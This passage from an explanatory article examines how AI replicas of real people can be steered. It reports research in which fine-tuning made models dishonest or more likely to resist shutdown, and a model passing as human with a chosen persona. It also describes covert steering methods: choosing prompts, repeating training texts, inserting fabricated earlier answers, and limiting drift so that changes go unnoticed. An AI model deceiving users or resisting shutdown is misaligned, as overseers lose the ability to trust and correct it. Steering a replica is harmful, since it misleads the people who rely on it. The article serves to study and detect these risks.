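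The same method would work on a replica. The operator of the founder's replica could try thirty system prompts, keep the one that makes the replica favour selling the firm, and then invite the family to question it as often as they like.

Cummins recommends choosing the set-up on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. In his first study, the best set-up on one half of the participants came within 0.003 of their correlation but was off by 0.381 on the other half. The best set-up in the larger second study generalized much better, scoring 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second.

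An operator could similarly choose a replica's prompt using some of the person's known answers and test it on others. This would expose many bad prompts, but several could pass and still produce different answers to a question the person never answered. Good results on one task are also weak evidence of good results on another. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full personal details did best in the second study but ranked around the 27th percentile in the first.

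### Persona prompts and the Turing test

In the three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute versions with students and online participants. Their persona prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. The comparison prompt did little more than tell the model that it was taking part in a Turing test.

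Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games with the persona prompt, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and in 36% with the basic prompt. For Meta's LLaMa 3.1 405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. The persona increased the odds of being picked almost fivefold for GPT-4.5 and about twofold for LLaMa. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts, so the 73% is the result for a prompt already selected for the task.

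The researchers later repeated the test with new participants and fifteen-minute chats. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that GPT-5 with a persona prompt passed in 59% of games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. In this experiment, people worked that out and put it in the prompt.

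A model can pass as a human much more easily than as a particular person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that a successful fictional persona is not evidence of a personality clone, because nobody has compared it with a real person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Who are you?*. They gave a model access to ten years of one researcher's messages through its prompt and retrieval, then asked friends and colleagues to tell the model from the researcher. The friends identified the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to rule out guessing.

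Judges in the Turing tests tended to take small typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a human. None of these has much to do with a person's opinions. An operator could use the prompt to make a replica more convincing without making its views more accurate, and listeners might trust those views because the replica sounds like the person.

### Loaded words and leading premises

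Other experiments vary the user's question instead of the system prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about ten contentious political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, both from autumn 2026.

In one test, researchers changed only the loaded words in a question. For example, they asked whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or, in another wording, to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". Across models and topics, such changes moved answers an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, toward the side that uses those words.

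The answer changed sides in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Newer models were not always more consistent. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in under 1%.

Another test put an assumption into the question. One version asked how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and the other asked how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs. The average gap was larger, at 1.14 points. This figure needs more caution because the opposing versions often asked about different claims, so in the multiple-choice format a model could agree with both without contradicting itself. Such cases made up 38% of the measured gap for the downloadable models. When the question begins with "how", a model may also be explaining only what the user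 asked it to explain. With a replica, though, readers could easily think the person endorses the premise.

*FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes leading questions that contain a false assumption from social pressure, where the user pushes the model toward an answer. A false assumption can mislead a model even if the user expresses no opinion.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested the effect of users' opinions separately, by placing a short biography of the user before neutral survey questions. When the biography called the user liberal instead of conservative, answers were more liberal by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. If replicas behave the same way, a dead politician's replica might give more conservative answers to a conservative grandson than to a liberal granddaughter, and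 each could conclude that the politician had agreed with them.

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) presents the same case twice, with the user asserting opposite verdicts, and varies how sure the user sounds, from "maybe" to "certain". Only the user's opinion changes between the two versions, so any consistent difference between the answers is due to that opinion. Someone could run the same test on a model that imitates a real person, even without seeing the model's system prompt.

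### Earlier answers in the same conversation

The order of questions can also matter, because a model's earlier answers stay in the prompt. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this in 22 downloadable models playing survey respondents. He wrote a yes or no answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, into the model's side of the conversation. He then asked a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions differed by a single token, so any change in the log-odds of the second answer came from that token. He also averaged over prompts that listed "yes" and "no" in opposite orders, so that the order of the options wouldn't affect the result.

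The first answer influenced the second in every model. A yes to the first question could make a yes to the second more or less likely, depending on the pair. Armstrong traced most of the effect to one shared pattern in each model's internal activity. When he removed it, at most 17% of the effect remained.

Armstrong wrote these first answers rather than letting the models choose them, and an operator who controls the conversation history could do the same. For example, the operator could insert a line in which the founder's replica says the firm is in decline, and then ask about the sale. Even without inserting anything, an interviewer who knows how the replica tends to answer could start with questions that make it more likely to say yes to the last one.

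### One question put three ways

Suppose the founder's family asks her replica about the sale. The letters, like the founder, are invented.

| Version | What the user asks | What else is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Should the family sell the firm? | A short description of the founder |
| Leading premise | Since the firm cannot survive alone, should the family sell it? | The same description |
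| Selected quotations | Should the family sell the firm? | The same description and three sentences from her letters, all in favour of selling |

The neutral version still depends on the description, but it gives the replica no reason to favour either answer. The leading version adds a claim about the firm's finances. If the claim is false, the replica may give advice that fits the claim but not the real firm. The real founder could have replied that people had been predicting the firm's collapse for thirty years. The replica could say this too, but only if something in its prompt or weights makes it likely.

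If the replica uses retrieval, the premise may also affect which letters the software retrieves. The words "cannot survive" could match letters from the firm's worst years, so the software would supply gloomier evidence than it would for the neutral question. The user might then take those letters as independent support for the premise.

In the version with selected quotations, the question is neutral and every sentence is genuine, so a family member who saw only the conversation would have nothing to object to. They would need both the prompt and the rest of the letters to detect the selection. If twelve passages discuss selling, six on each side, three drawn at random would all favour a sale about 9% of the time, so one lopsided set is weak evidence of deliberate selection. If the same thing happened on five unrelated questions, each with a similar balance of passages, the chance would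 be about six in a million. Retrieval does not draw at random, so there might still be an innocent explanation, but the family would have good reason to ask for one.

The statements in the benchmark by Miehling and colleagues resemble selected quotations because they are all first-person sentences from one side, although no particular person wrote them. Cummins varied how much real background the model received. In his second study, half of the ten best set-ups used a reduced profile that left out the explicitly political answers, so giving a model less material does not always make it less accurate. But we can learn little from this about the effect of choosing material for its slant.

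The family could check the founder's replica by asking it the neutral question many times with each of three sets of quotations: three in favour of selling, three against, and a balanced set. If the answer followed the quotations, that would show that her letters don't settle whether to sell and that whoever picks the quotations largely decides the answer.

### People are swayed too

These effects may not be unique to language models, and a leading question might have swayed the founder herself. Psychologists have shown for decades that people answer differently when the same choice is worded differently, and *DeFrame* (2026) describes language models as sensitive to framing "like humans".

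This is a good reason not to require a replica to give the same answers however a question is framed. The real person's probabilities, q(y | x) in the earlier notation, depend on the wording too, so a faithful replica should change its answers in the same direction as the person would, and by about as much. If the founder always bristled at pessimism, telling her that the firm was failing might have made her less willing to sell, and a good replica would react the same way.

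The framing experiments do not establish that models respond to framing as people do. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested only models, so the 1.14-point shift they found could be larger or smaller than the shift in people. There is also some evidence that models can respond too little to changes in wording. Cummins describes a study by Schröder and colleagues in which small wording changes altered the meaning of a moral scenario. People adjusted their judgments, but the models gave nearly the same ratings.

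People also have defences that a replica may lack. They can remember that someone asked the same thing yesterday in different words, complain about the question, or correct the record after seeing how someone used their answer. If a replica has no memory between conversations, someone can try forty wordings on it in an afternoon, and the person it imitates may not be there to object to the one that produced the desired answer.

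### From experiments to operators

These studies measure how a model's answers change when a researcher deliberately changes the prompt, but not how often operators do the same or how much effort they put into it. The operator of a commercial replica may never have thought about its politics, or may have tested hundreds of prompts to find the one that keeps customers talking, and that choice of prompt could change the replica's opinions as a side effect.

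The experiments also differ from ordinary use, and it is hard to say whether, on balance, they overstate or understate how far prompts shift a model's answers. Bućan and colleagues made models choose one of five labels, which may exaggerate the shifts by turning an uncertain answer into a definite one. Most of the experiments use isolated questions, while a user may talk to a replica for months. A long prompt full of someone's real opinions might keep a replica's answers more consistent than a bare persona does, but it also gives the operator more material to select from.

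Sometimes nobody writes the prompt. Bućan and colleagues note that software can now infer a profile from a user's past conversations and refine it automatically. If a replica built this way gave slanted answers, its operator could truthfully say that no one had intended the slant. To trace the slant, an investigator would need the earlier versions of the prompt and the score the software was optimizing.

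## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

An operator who fine-tunes a replica decides which texts to include and how often to repeat each one. Either choice can change the replica's opinions without altering a word the person wrote, and no version of the prompt would reveal this steering.

### How the mix of texts sets the answer

Take the simplest case, in which every training text answers the same yes/no question. Let w be the share of the training text that answers yes, counting repeats, and let p be the model's probability of saying yes. The average loss is

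L(p) = −w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p)

The first term grows when the model gives yes too little probability, and the second grows when it gives no too little. At the minimum the slope is zero:

−w/p + (1 − w)/(1 − p) = 0

Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives w(1 − p) = (1 − w)p, so p = w. The slope increases with p between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum.

Training therefore pushes the model to match the proportions in the data rather than give the majority answer every time. If 90% of the texts answer yes, the average loss is 0.325 when the model assigns yes a probability of 0.9. At 0.99, the average loss rises to 0.470 because the loss on the texts that answer no doubles.

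Now suppose a person left 100 texts of equal length. The 90 early ones all answer yes, and the 10 late ones, written after a change of mind, all answer no. The operator can repeat the late texts as often as they like:

| Copies of each late text | Yes texts to no texts | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 to 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 90 to 20 | 82% |
| 9 | 90 to 90 | 50% |
| 36 | 90 to 360 | 20% |

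Using m copies of the late texts lowers the log-odds of a yes by ln m. A 90% probability of yes corresponds to log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, so nine copies bring it down to 50%. Deleting 80 of the early texts would have the same effect. Anyone who knew the person's complete works could spot the deletion from a list of the corpus, but repetition leaves the list unchanged.

None of these settings is neutral. If each text is used once, the replica answers as the person did over their whole career, weighted by how much they wrote in each period. If the person firmly changed their mind, they would now say no almost every time, but even with 36 copies the replica would still say yes one time in five. The same problem arises with the early and late Dennett. Length also matters. Training usually weights texts by their number of tokens, so one long book can outweigh dozens of letters.

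### Why real models depart from the rule

The derivation treats p as a single number that training can set freely. A real model computes p from weights it also uses for every other question, so training on texts about other subjects can also change p. For example, training a replica on someone's letters about household debt might make it more cautious about a business loan, even if no letter mentions one. A replica would be of little use without this kind of generalisation.

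Dates can make the shares almost irrelevant. If every text carries its year, a model can learn to answer yes after an early date and no after a late one. In the example above, this would reduce the loss to zero, while a model that ignores dates can do no better than 0.325. The answer would then depend on which period the prompt resembles. An operator could put a late year in the prompt to get the person's latest view, or an early year to get the earlier one.

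A text can also suggest its period without a date. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A replica trained on someone's old letters might similarly pick up the attitudes of the time along with the vocabulary, including attitudes the writer rejected.

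Overfitting causes a different kind of error. With nine copies and four epochs, the model sees each of the ten late texts 36 times, but the repetition adds no new information about what the person thought. The model may memorise the wording, then answer no to a question phrased like one of those texts and yes to the same question phrased differently.

Before fine-tuning, a model is already more likely to give some answers than others. If the original model answers yes 30% of the time, 90% of the answers in the corpus are yes, and the operator stops after a short run, the replica may answer yes at a rate between 30% and 90%.

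### How much text an imitation needs

A model can learn to imitate a person's writing style convincingly from little text. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that writes e-mails in its user's style. They had a language model write an instruction that could have produced each of the user's real e-mails, such as a request to arrange a meeting. They then fine-tuned a small open model to write the e-mails from the instructions.

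One study trained models for seven people on between 25 and 150 e-mails each. With 25 e-mails, a score for matching words and phrases in the person's real e-mails reached about 90% of its value with the full training set. With 75 to 100, the score was essentially the same as with the full set, although a score for overall similarity of style took longer to level off.

The researchers also asked people to judge whether e-mails supposedly written by someone they knew were credible or suspicious. Each source supplied 25 e-mails in total:

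| Source of the e-mails | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|
| The real person | 6 of 25 |
| Model trained on 80% of the person's e-mails | 7 of 25 |
| Model trained on 75 e-mails | 8 of 25 |
| Same model without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 |

The judges knew that a computer had written some of the e-mails, so they were probably warier than an ordinary recipient. But 25 e-mails per source are too few to show that the model fine-tuned on 75 e-mails was as convincing as the real person. The gap between the fine-tuned models and the original model is more reliable.

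Another study from the same year seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained models on the writing of ten authors, including Jane Austen and P. G. Wodehouse, taken from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They used different shares of an 80,000-token corpus, then used a separate program to predict which of the ten authors each output imitated. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

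| Share of the corpus | Approximate tokens | Correct author identified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 11% |
| 35% | 28,000 | 44% |
| 70% | 56,000 | 81% |
| 100% | 80,000 | 88% |

The e-mail models were probably trained on less text than the 35% models here. Nicolicioiu and colleagues report that their model generates about 16 tokens a second on a laptop and takes about 6.2 seconds to write an average e-mail, so an average e-mail is about 100 tokens and 75 e-mails would contain only about 7,500.

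One likely reason the results differ is the amount of training. The 75-e-mail models went through their data 11 times. Liu and colleagues' models went through theirs three times, whatever the share of text, so the model with 5% of the text received only about 5% as much training as the model with all of it. The models with small shares may have failed mainly because their training stopped too soon.

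Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues put five excerpts from an author, about 1,300 tokens in all, into the original model's prompt, the program identified the right author 69% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on 28,000 tokens. A few pages evidently contain enough information to make an author recognisable, even if three passes of fine-tuning do not extract it.

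The tasks also differed. An e-mail assistant receives an instruction that already contains the content, and greetings and sign-offs are easy to copy. The author models had to continue a short opening for 256 tokens. The standards of success differed too, since a friend can find an e-mail credible even if it isn't distinctive enough to identify its writer among ten candidates. In a separate test, people who knew two of the e-mail writers tried to match outputs to the right one of four models. For those two writers, they were right about 64% of the time, and most of their mistakes confused one with the other.

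Newer work has not established a minimum. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 authors. Readers compared its imitations with those by graduates of creative-writing programmes. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that readers with the same training would choose the AI version as closer to the author's style 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. When the AI models were prompted with instructions and examples but not fine-tuned, the trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations.

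The size of the corpus made no systematic difference to readers' preferences, but every corpus was large. The paper's cost figures imply about 0.9 million to 11 million training tokens per author, counting any repeats, so we can't infer from this what would happen with a few thousand.

Adding more examples to a prompt may stop helping after the first few. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and reports the best results with five. Imitating people who are not famous writers may be harder. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested imitation from a handful of e-mails, blog posts or news articles and concludes that models still struggle with the styles of everyday authors.

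All these studies measure style, so they don't show that 75 e-mails are enough to reproduce someone's opinions. A person may mention politics in two of those e-mails and never mention religion. The replica would still answer questions about both in the person's style, but its opinions would come mostly from the original model or from whoever wrote the prompt.

Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, showed how easily a model can imitate a person's writing style while saying things that person never said. They fine-tuned one model on the e-mails of each of two employees of Enron, the American energy company, and asked both models for a letter confessing to repeated thefts from a friend's wallet. Each model wrote the letter in its employee's style. Iofinova and colleagues estimate that such training takes a few hours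 on a graphics card costing about $1,200. Their main concern is fraud, but an operator could use the same method to make a replica endorse something.

### A business lesson that made a model less honest

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

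Removing it weakened the model's business ability. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. At the maximum effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the high setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, but did not show the same misconduct. Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore the business ability without the dishonesty.

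This is a company's account of its own model, not a controlled experiment. Anthropic changed other things between the two versions. In the system card, it says the business training contributed to the dishonesty but doesn't estimate how much. Still, the company had good reason to want an honest model, and it could run far more tests than the operator of a family's replica could afford.

Researchers have caused similar effects on purpose. In one well-known experiment, which Ye and colleagues also discuss, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. The business training is more worrying for ordinary developers because its purpose was legitimate.

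### Predicting side effects from the data

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, most of them built by hand. Ye and colleagues automated the search. They looked for sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary training data but made a chosen behaviour more common after fine-tuning, an effect a reader would not expect.

They found 6,575 such sets across eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, giving bad advice about drunk driving, showing distress and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. One set contained everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it reacted to criticism with repeated apologies.

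Most of the effects also appeared in models other than the small one used in the search. When the researchers trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the sets produced the behaviour in all five. The most surprising effects were less robust. The figure was 53% for sets where three AI auditors had all guessed the effect wrong, compared with 84% for sets where all three had predicted it.

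Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and choose, from a list of the eight behaviours, one that the data would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 participants. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same task.

| How answers were scored | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
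| Any behaviour the data caused counts as correct | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the behaviour the search was aiming for counts | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

Most sets caused several behaviours, so chance is as high as 50% under the first rule and the 86% score is less impressive than it looks. About 67% of the sets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored that much and beaten the human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second rule is a better test of whether a reader has understood a particular dataset. Under that rule, the model still did much better than the researchers, but it missed the intended behaviour more than 40% of the time.

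The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each set and usually looked at only ten of its examples, so a careful auditor with a week might do better. But the participants had a list of eight possible effects, which someone reading a real corpus would not have.

The number 6,575 also doesn't measure how common side effects are, because the search was designed to find them. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. All the datasets were synthetic and much smaller than those companies use. The study does show that a dataset can look harmless to an expert and still change a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject.

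### Selecting data under a limit on drift

If reading the data is unreliable, a developer can measure how it would change the model. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) choose training examples that improve one task while limiting changes to the model's other behavior, which they call off-target drift. The developer supplies a large pool of possible examples, a small set that represents the target task, and reference prompts on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

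They measure drift D as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the reference prompts before and after training. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small change in the weights, written Δθ,

D ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where the matrix F records how sensitive those answers are to each direction of change. If g is the direction that increases the loss on the target task fastest, the method looks for the Δθ that makes −gᵀΔθ as large as possible while keeping ½ΔθᵀFΔθ within a budget ρ and the overall size of the change within a second limit. When both limits apply, the best change is proportional to

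−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and the number α depends on the limits. In effect, the formula shrinks movement in directions that would disturb the reference answers. The software then picks real examples whose combined effect comes close to this ideal change.

A drift limit also restricts how much more likely a particular kind of bad answer can become. Averaged over the reference prompts, the probability of any chosen kind of answer can rise by at most √(D/2), so a drift of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 10 percentage points.

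Jung and colleagues compared their method with random selection and three established ways of choosing data. Each result is an average over three runs:

| Training goal | Improvement on the goal | Change in protected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 13.2 points (others 11.6 to 13.6) | Stereotype score up 0.15 (others up 0.54 to 1.16) |
| Medical questions | 1.5 points (others 2.1 to 3.9) | Truthfulness down 3.8 points (others down 6.2 to 8.3) |
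| Emotional support | 0.039 on the test's own scale (others 0.037 to 0.053) | Mathematics up 8.4 points (others up 6.4 to 7.2) |
| Following instructions | 4.1 points (others −0.4 to 3.5) | General knowledge up 0.5 points (others −0.8 to 0.5) |

The trade-off is clearest in the medical experiment, where the method lost about half as much truthfulness as the worst alternative but achieved less than half the best alternative's improvement in medicine. Most of the examples that helped with medical questions also pushed the model in directions that affected the protected behaviour. The emotional-support experiment had almost no such overlap, and every method improved the protected abilities. The stereotype result is less certain because the score varied a lot between runs.

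A simpler remedy is to add a penalty for drift to the training loss. In the yes/no case, let b be the original model's probability of yes and λ the strength of the penalty. The minimum then moves from p = w to

p = (w + λb) / (1 + λ)

If yes makes up 90% of the answers in the corpus and 30% of the original model's answers, then with λ = 1 it makes up 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers. The penalty pulls every protected answer back toward the original model's, whether or not the developer wanted the change. Jung and colleagues tested such penalties with two of the other methods and found that the penalties reduced drift but generally made performance on the target task somewhat worse.

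Both remedies require someone to name the behaviour to protect. In one experiment, a measure of social bias was preserved even though it was not among the reference prompts, so protection can extend a little beyond the behaviours those prompts cover. But a developer who left out honesty could not count on it being protected. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete reference set may underestimate the true drift.

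The choice is harder for replicas, because training is meant to move the model away from its usual answers and toward one person's. An operator building the founder's replica would want her bluntness to replace the assistant's politeness, but would not want training on her letters to make the replica worse at arithmetic. For many opinions, it is unclear whether a change is a success or a side effect. An operator with a preferred answer could use the method to change the replica's view on selling the firm without changing any answers the family is likely to check.

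### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for side effects inside the model. A persona vector is a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Anthropic's researchers find one by comparing a model's activity when it displays the trait with its activity when it doesn't, according to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*. They have done this for traits including malice, flattery and making things up, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

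In simplified form, the vector is v = h₁ − h₀, where h₁ is the average activity with the trait and h₀ is the average without it. Adding a multiple of v to the activity while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The researchers can also estimate the trait's strength as the model is trained or used by measuring how far the activity points along v.

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's personality as a side effect. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), training on insecure code moves a model along a general direction for malice because that is easier to learn than a narrow habit of writing bad code. In experiments the paper describes, persona vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning would cause. Adding the vector brought on the bad behaviour, and subtracting the vector suppressed it.

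The directions seem to exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early stages of an open model's pretraining and found that they still changed the behaviour of the finished model. The paper concludes that later training mostly adjusts how strongly the traits appear. If that holds for replicas, fine-tuning on a corpus strengthens some of the traits that the original model already had and weakens others, so a few irritable letters could make a replica hostile in general.

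Anthropic's researchers used the vectors in three ways. Before training, they screened real conversations for examples likely to strengthen an unwanted trait, and The Decoder reports that they found some that neither human readers nor an AI judge would have flagged. During training, they added the unwanted vector on purpose, then removed it afterwards. The idea, which they compare to a vaccine, is that if the vector already makes the model flatter users, the model will learn less of it from the data. This method kept behaviour good with little or no loss on a general knowledge test. After training, they subtracted vectors, which worked but made the model less capable.

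These results are promising for broad traits. An operator could use a persona vector for flattery to detect that training on the founder's thank-you letters had made her replica too agreeable, but would still need to judge from other evidence how agreeable she really was. The method also works only for traits that someone has defined in advance. A view on whether to sell a particular firm may not have a distinct direction in the model's activations, and nobody would look for one unless they already suspected a problem.

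### Steering without knowing it

Suppose most of the founder's surviving letters are negotiations with suppliers. The operator includes all of them in the training data, each once, hoping only to capture how she wrote. Training might also make the replica treat every conversation as a negotiation, so that it withholds information from her children when they ask about the firm. The replica would then misrepresent how she spoke to her family, even though the letters were genuine and the operator was honest.

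This example goes beyond what the studies above measured. Anthropic's business training did not use a collection of one person's letters, and Ye and colleagues produced their datasets through a deliberate search. The risk from an ordinary personal corpus could be much smaller. It could also be hard to notice, because relatives would tend to attribute any odd new trait to the founder's character.

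If the family's adviser read the whole corpus and found nothing slanted about a sale, that would rule out the crudest kinds of steering. But some texts could have been repeated many times in training, which only the training settings would show, and texts on other subjects could have affected what the model says about a sale as a side effect. The adviser would need the settings and the finished model as well as the letters.

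The adviser could train a second model in the same way on letters by another business owner from the same period, then ask both fine-tuned models and the original about selling a family firm. If both fine-tuned models favoured a sale more than the original did, the cause might be business correspondence in general rather than the founder's own views. The adviser should repeat each training run several times, because some of the effects that Ye and colleagues found did not recur when the models were retrained.

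## Studies that compare replicas with the people they imitate

One odd answer from a replica is weak evidence of steering, because a replica can misrepresent someone even when its operator is trying to be faithful. To notice steering, the founder's family would need to know how often, and in which direction, honestly built replicas tend to err. Researchers have measured this by building replicas of living people and asking both the same questions.

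The best-known results seem to conflict, but much of the difference comes from how the studies measured accuracy. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that replicas reproduce people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduce their own. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found an average correlation of 0.20 between replicas' answers and people's.

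### Interviews with a thousand Americans

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interviews covered their life stories and views on current issues, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To get an answer from a replica, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

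The replicas and the people then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The people answered twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were. In the 2024 version of the paper, the replicas chose the same option as the person 68.85% of the time, and the people repeated their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.85, which is the replicas' accuracy relative to the people's own consistency rather than the share of answers they matched.

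A revised version from November 2026 uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds replicas that receive survey answers as well as the interview. These replicas match people's answers 72.8% of the time, while people match their own answers 79.5% of the time, a ratio of about 92%. The 79.5% figure differs from its 2024 equivalent, so the scoring can't have been identical, and the rise in the ratio from 85% to 92% is not a reliable measure of progress.

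The revision also lets readers see how much of the score is specific to the individual. If a is a replica's accuracy, m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and h is the rate at which people repeat their own answers, then the replica closes (a − m) / (h − m) of the gap between m and h.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
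| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the ratio in the headlines without using any information about the individual. The best prompted replicas do much better, and closing two-thirds of the gap is a substantial achievement.

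A replica can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own. Suppose someone would say yes to a question on 90% of days. Their answers on two separate days match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a program that always says yes matches them 90% of the time. The ratio of the program's accuracy to the person's own consistency is then 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110%.

Park and colleagues also looked at where the correct answers come from. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer it for about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the replica presumably relies on what the model has learned about people in general. Replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to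 68.7%, so the participants' own wording contributed very little.

The replicas did worse at predicting what people do. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompted replicas predicted these choices more accurately than simply guessing the average choice, and adding interviews and surveys didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

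### The same people, new questions

Peng and colleagues worked with a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, had collected from 2,058 Americans. Each person answered about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and background, and later repeated some of the tasks. For yes/no questions, accuracy is simply whether two answers match. For numerical ones it is

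1 − |replica's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers

A replica that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833, so a near miss gets most of the credit. On this measure, people reproduced their own answers with 81.7% accuracy, and the replicas reached about 72%, which is 88% of the people's accuracy.

For the new test, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 further studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers registered the outcomes and the basic scoring method in advance. Each replica's prompt contained the person's answers to the 500 earlier questions.

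| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the replicas 500 answers instead of no personal information raised accuracy by 0.014. The difference between 500 answers and 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the replicas' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

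Park and colleagues report much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because the two groups calculated them differently. For each person, Park and colleagues correlated the replica's answers with the person's own across questions. A replica can do well on that measure by learning which questions get high answers from almost everybody. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, so replicas that all give the same answer get no credit.

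### A question that 80% of people answer yes

Agreement can be high even when correlation is low. Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question and 20 answer no. A replica that answers yes for everyone agrees with 80% of them, but its answers give no information about which 20 people answered no.

Now suppose that 80% of the replicas also say yes, with correlation r between replicas and people. For a share s of yes answers on both sides, the rate of agreement is

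A = 1 − 2s(1 − s)(1 − r)

With s = 0.8 this becomes 1 − 0.32(1 − r).

| Replicas | Correlation | Agreement | Of the 20 who say no, replicas that also say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Undefined | 80% | 0 |
| Yes for a random 80% | 0 | 68% | 4 |
| Slightly personal | 0.20 | 74% | 7 |
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 20 |

Among the imperfect replicas, only the slightly personal ones contain any information about individuals, yet they agree with people less often than the replica that always says yes. They would need a correlation above 0.375 to agree more often than it does. A developer who judged replicas by agreement alone would therefore prefer the one that always says yes, which leaves out every minority view.

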